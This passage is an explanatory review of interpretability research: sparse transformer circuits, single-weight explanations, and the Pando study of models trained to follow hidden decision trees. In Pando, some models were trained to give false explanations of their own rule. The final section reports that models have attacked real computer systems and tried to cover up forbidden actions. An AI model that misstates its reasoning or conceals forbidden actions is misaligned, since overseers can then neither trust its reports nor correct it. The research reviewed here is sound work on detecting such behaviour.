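Someone who spent ten seconds on each neuron, the rate assumed earlier for the tests in a tree, would need 20 weeks of full-time work to read the 286,000 neurons behind a single token. The loan tree needs only two tests to make a prediction. The model's neurons don't all matter equally, and a rougher account could leave many out. Even so, a language model whose neurons all had clear meanings would be decomposable but not simulatable, like the linear model with ten thousand genes.

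The reply also questions how selective the neurons really are. In two models with experts, the neurons seemed selective largely because the model had sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model may be different, since its sorting depends less on what the token is.

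### Training a network with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the network itself easier to read by training small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models.

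To measure the benefit of sparsity, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they used a program to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The program switched off as many parts as it could by freezing their outputs at their average values, while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

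In these circuits, a node is a single neuron or a place where the network reads or writes one channel, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A small circuit doesn't necessarily make sense, so Gao and colleagues studied three by hand, spending about a day on each.

### How the network closes a string

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

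It relies on an attention head, a part of an attention layer that works like a lookup. The head compares a number from the current token, the query, with a number from each earlier token, the key. It then copies a third number, the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. For a string that opens with a double quote, the circuit works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive output for an opening quote of either type. A second neuron has a positive output for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote.
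2. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key. The last token's query is always positive, so the head finds the opening quote wherever it is.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the last token. Here it is positive, so the network predicts a double quote. A negative number would have led to a single quote.

The network could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit. The circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the network to do this task.

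The circuit computes a function as simple as a tree with one test, "Was the opening quote double?" It also shows how the network stores the answer while it processes the rest of the string, and a programmer can understand what each step means. In this one case, reading a language model is much like reading a small tree. But the circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

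### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

The second circuit determines whether a list of numbers should end with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. The network first detects each opening bracket. An attention head then averages this signal over all the tokens so far to measure nesting depth. A second head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets.

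An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, but the same two among 200 tokens give 0.01. One opening bracket among 20 tokens gives 0.05, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the network to close long nested lists with too few brackets. They also expected an unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment to make the network treat a flat list as nested. Both predictions were correct.

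They ran the test with long lists on the whole network, so cutting out the circuit did not cause the failure. Long lists also caused dense models of similar ability to fail, though nobody had read those models' weights. This is the study's best evidence that the researchers had understood something. They could foresee the failure, much as researchers could foresee the apartment-price model's mistakes from its weights, and so they met Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's test for grasping a model.

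The bracket circuit is less tidy than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account leaves out other parts that have another 1,217 connections. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. It seems to store the variable's name where the program creates the variable, then use the name to find that place again later. Gao and colleagues are less certain about this circuit. They picked all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, so the circuits for the other 17 tasks may be harder to explain.

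### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to narrow the gap, but don't think sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A wider network with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, so total size alone doesn't set the limit.

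The alternative is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal numbers and those of an existing dense model. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote from double to single and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to predict a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second example, where the choice was between a colon and a new line. Both models had only four layers, and two examples are not enough to show that the sparse model works in the same way as the dense one.

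Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing parts at their average values is also an imperfect check on a circuit. In 2026 Drori, who trained sparse models on simple stories, published a post titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit explains what some weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines whether a single weight has one describable purpose across all of a model's training text.

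Researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short Python tests that might describe those places. For one weight, a successful test checked whether the current token was "import" or "from".

To score a test, they put the weight back only where the test applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere does 100 units of damage. Restoring it where the test applies repairs 90 units, and restoring it everywhere else repairs 10. The score is the smaller of these two numbers:

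share repaired where the test applies = 0.90
1 − share repaired elsewhere = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

A weight passes if its best test scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition rules out tests that are always true, which would score perfectly but describe nothing. A random test that applies to half of the text would score about 0.5.

The researchers compared the sparse OpenAI model with two models by Drori, one sparse and one dense, and with Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

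| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first column scores the tests on the same text the language model used to propose them, so some weights pass by luck. The last column counts a weight only if its average score on ten new samples is high enough and reliably better than chance. Most of the dense models' weights that pass in the first column fail in the last.

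The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which matches none of the columns, and the paper doesn't explain the calculation. The range probably reflects a looser standard than the last column, since a single check gives between 17% and 37%. Weights with large effects also passed more often, at about one in four. The stricter figures are safer to use, though even they depend on the language model that writes the tests. Changing that model moved the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models tested.

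Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the weights that are exactly zero as explained, and correctly conclude that the great majority of parameters in a sparse model have an explanation. But all of the model's behavior comes from the nonzero weights, and at least 85% of those failed the strict test. In a decision tree, by contrast, the test at every node has an exact description.

Some of the failures may come from the method. The tests use only nearby tokens, so they can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best test that used only the current token scored −0.98. When the tests could also use the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the test describes when the weight matters but not what it does.

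Descriptions of single weights can also add detail to descriptions of neurons. One neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a simple detector of speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". Of its 20 most influential incoming weights, six respond to speech verbs. Three others lower its output for verbs like "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. "Speech-verb detector" is a fair label, but it would not help anyone predict these effects.

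### Hiding a decision tree in a language model

Explanations of a language model are hard to check because nobody knows the correct one. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, avoided this problem by training language models to follow known decision trees. They then tested whether interpretability tools could help recover the trees.

Researchers trained 720 versions of a small language model, each to follow its own random decision tree of depth one to four. An input described ten features of, say, a car, and the model answered whether to buy it. A third of the models also learned to give their real rule as an explanation. Another third learned to give a false explanation based on features the tree didn't use, and the rest didn't learn to give explanations.

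An AI agent saw a model's decisions on ten random inputs. In most conditions, it also saw the results of one tool. The agent wrote down the rule it thought the model was following, and a second AI system applied that rule to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the second system's predictions matched the model's decisions.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
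|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

(The margin of error is about two percentage points.)

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as looking inside. When it didn't, only gradients and relevance patching improved on the ten examples. Gradients measure how sensitive the decision is to each feature, and relevance patching refines that idea. Three other tools did not help: the logit lens, which translates the numbers in each layer into words; circuit tracing, which maps how internal concepts influence one another; and sparse autoencoders.

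The tools that failed probably did so because they picked up the wrong information. A model that reads about a red car has to represent "red" somewhere, even if colour doesn't affect its decision. Zhong and colleagues checked what made each tool's scores vary from feature to feature. For relevance patching, 56% of the variation depended on whether the tree used the feature. For the logit lens, only 2% did, while 47% depended on which feature it was.

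Even the best tool did poorly on larger trees. At depth four, the agent with relevance patching was right 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the agent that had only examples and up to 60% for always giving the more common answer. The tool helped the agent find which features the tree used, but not the thresholds or how the tests fit together. A tree of this depth has 15 decision nodes, so anyone with a diagram of it could read the whole rule in a few minutes.

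A program that used no information from inside the models did almost as well as relevance patching. It assumed that the rule was a small tree and took a vote among all the sampled trees that fitted the ten examples. It was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false explanations. Knowing what kind of rule to expect therefore helped about as much as the best method of examining the model's parts.

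*Pando* gave the tools only ten random examples, too few to cover all 16 leaves of a tree of depth four. The tools' advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. In other ways, the setting was easier than a real investigation, because the ten features had names and the rule was short.

Zhong and colleagues' models follow the tree's rule in more than 95% of cases, but may arrive at their answers in a completely different way. As with the two iris trees, knowing which function a model computes doesn't reveal how it computes it. These models may have no decision nodes, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that they contain anything like a tree.

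### Why there is no complete account

The four leaves of the loan tree cover every possible applicant, so a reader can work out what the tree will never do. The string-closing circuit doesn't allow this, because it only explains how one small network chooses between two quote marks in a set of prepared examples. Unusual code could activate other parts of the network that nobody has examined.

Larger models are harder to explain completely. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behavior in more capable models would be extremely large, and that people might need other AI systems to understand them. They also think such models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

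Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down completely into parts that people can understand. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to a particular act. Explaining one act can help with that even if most of the model remains unexplained.
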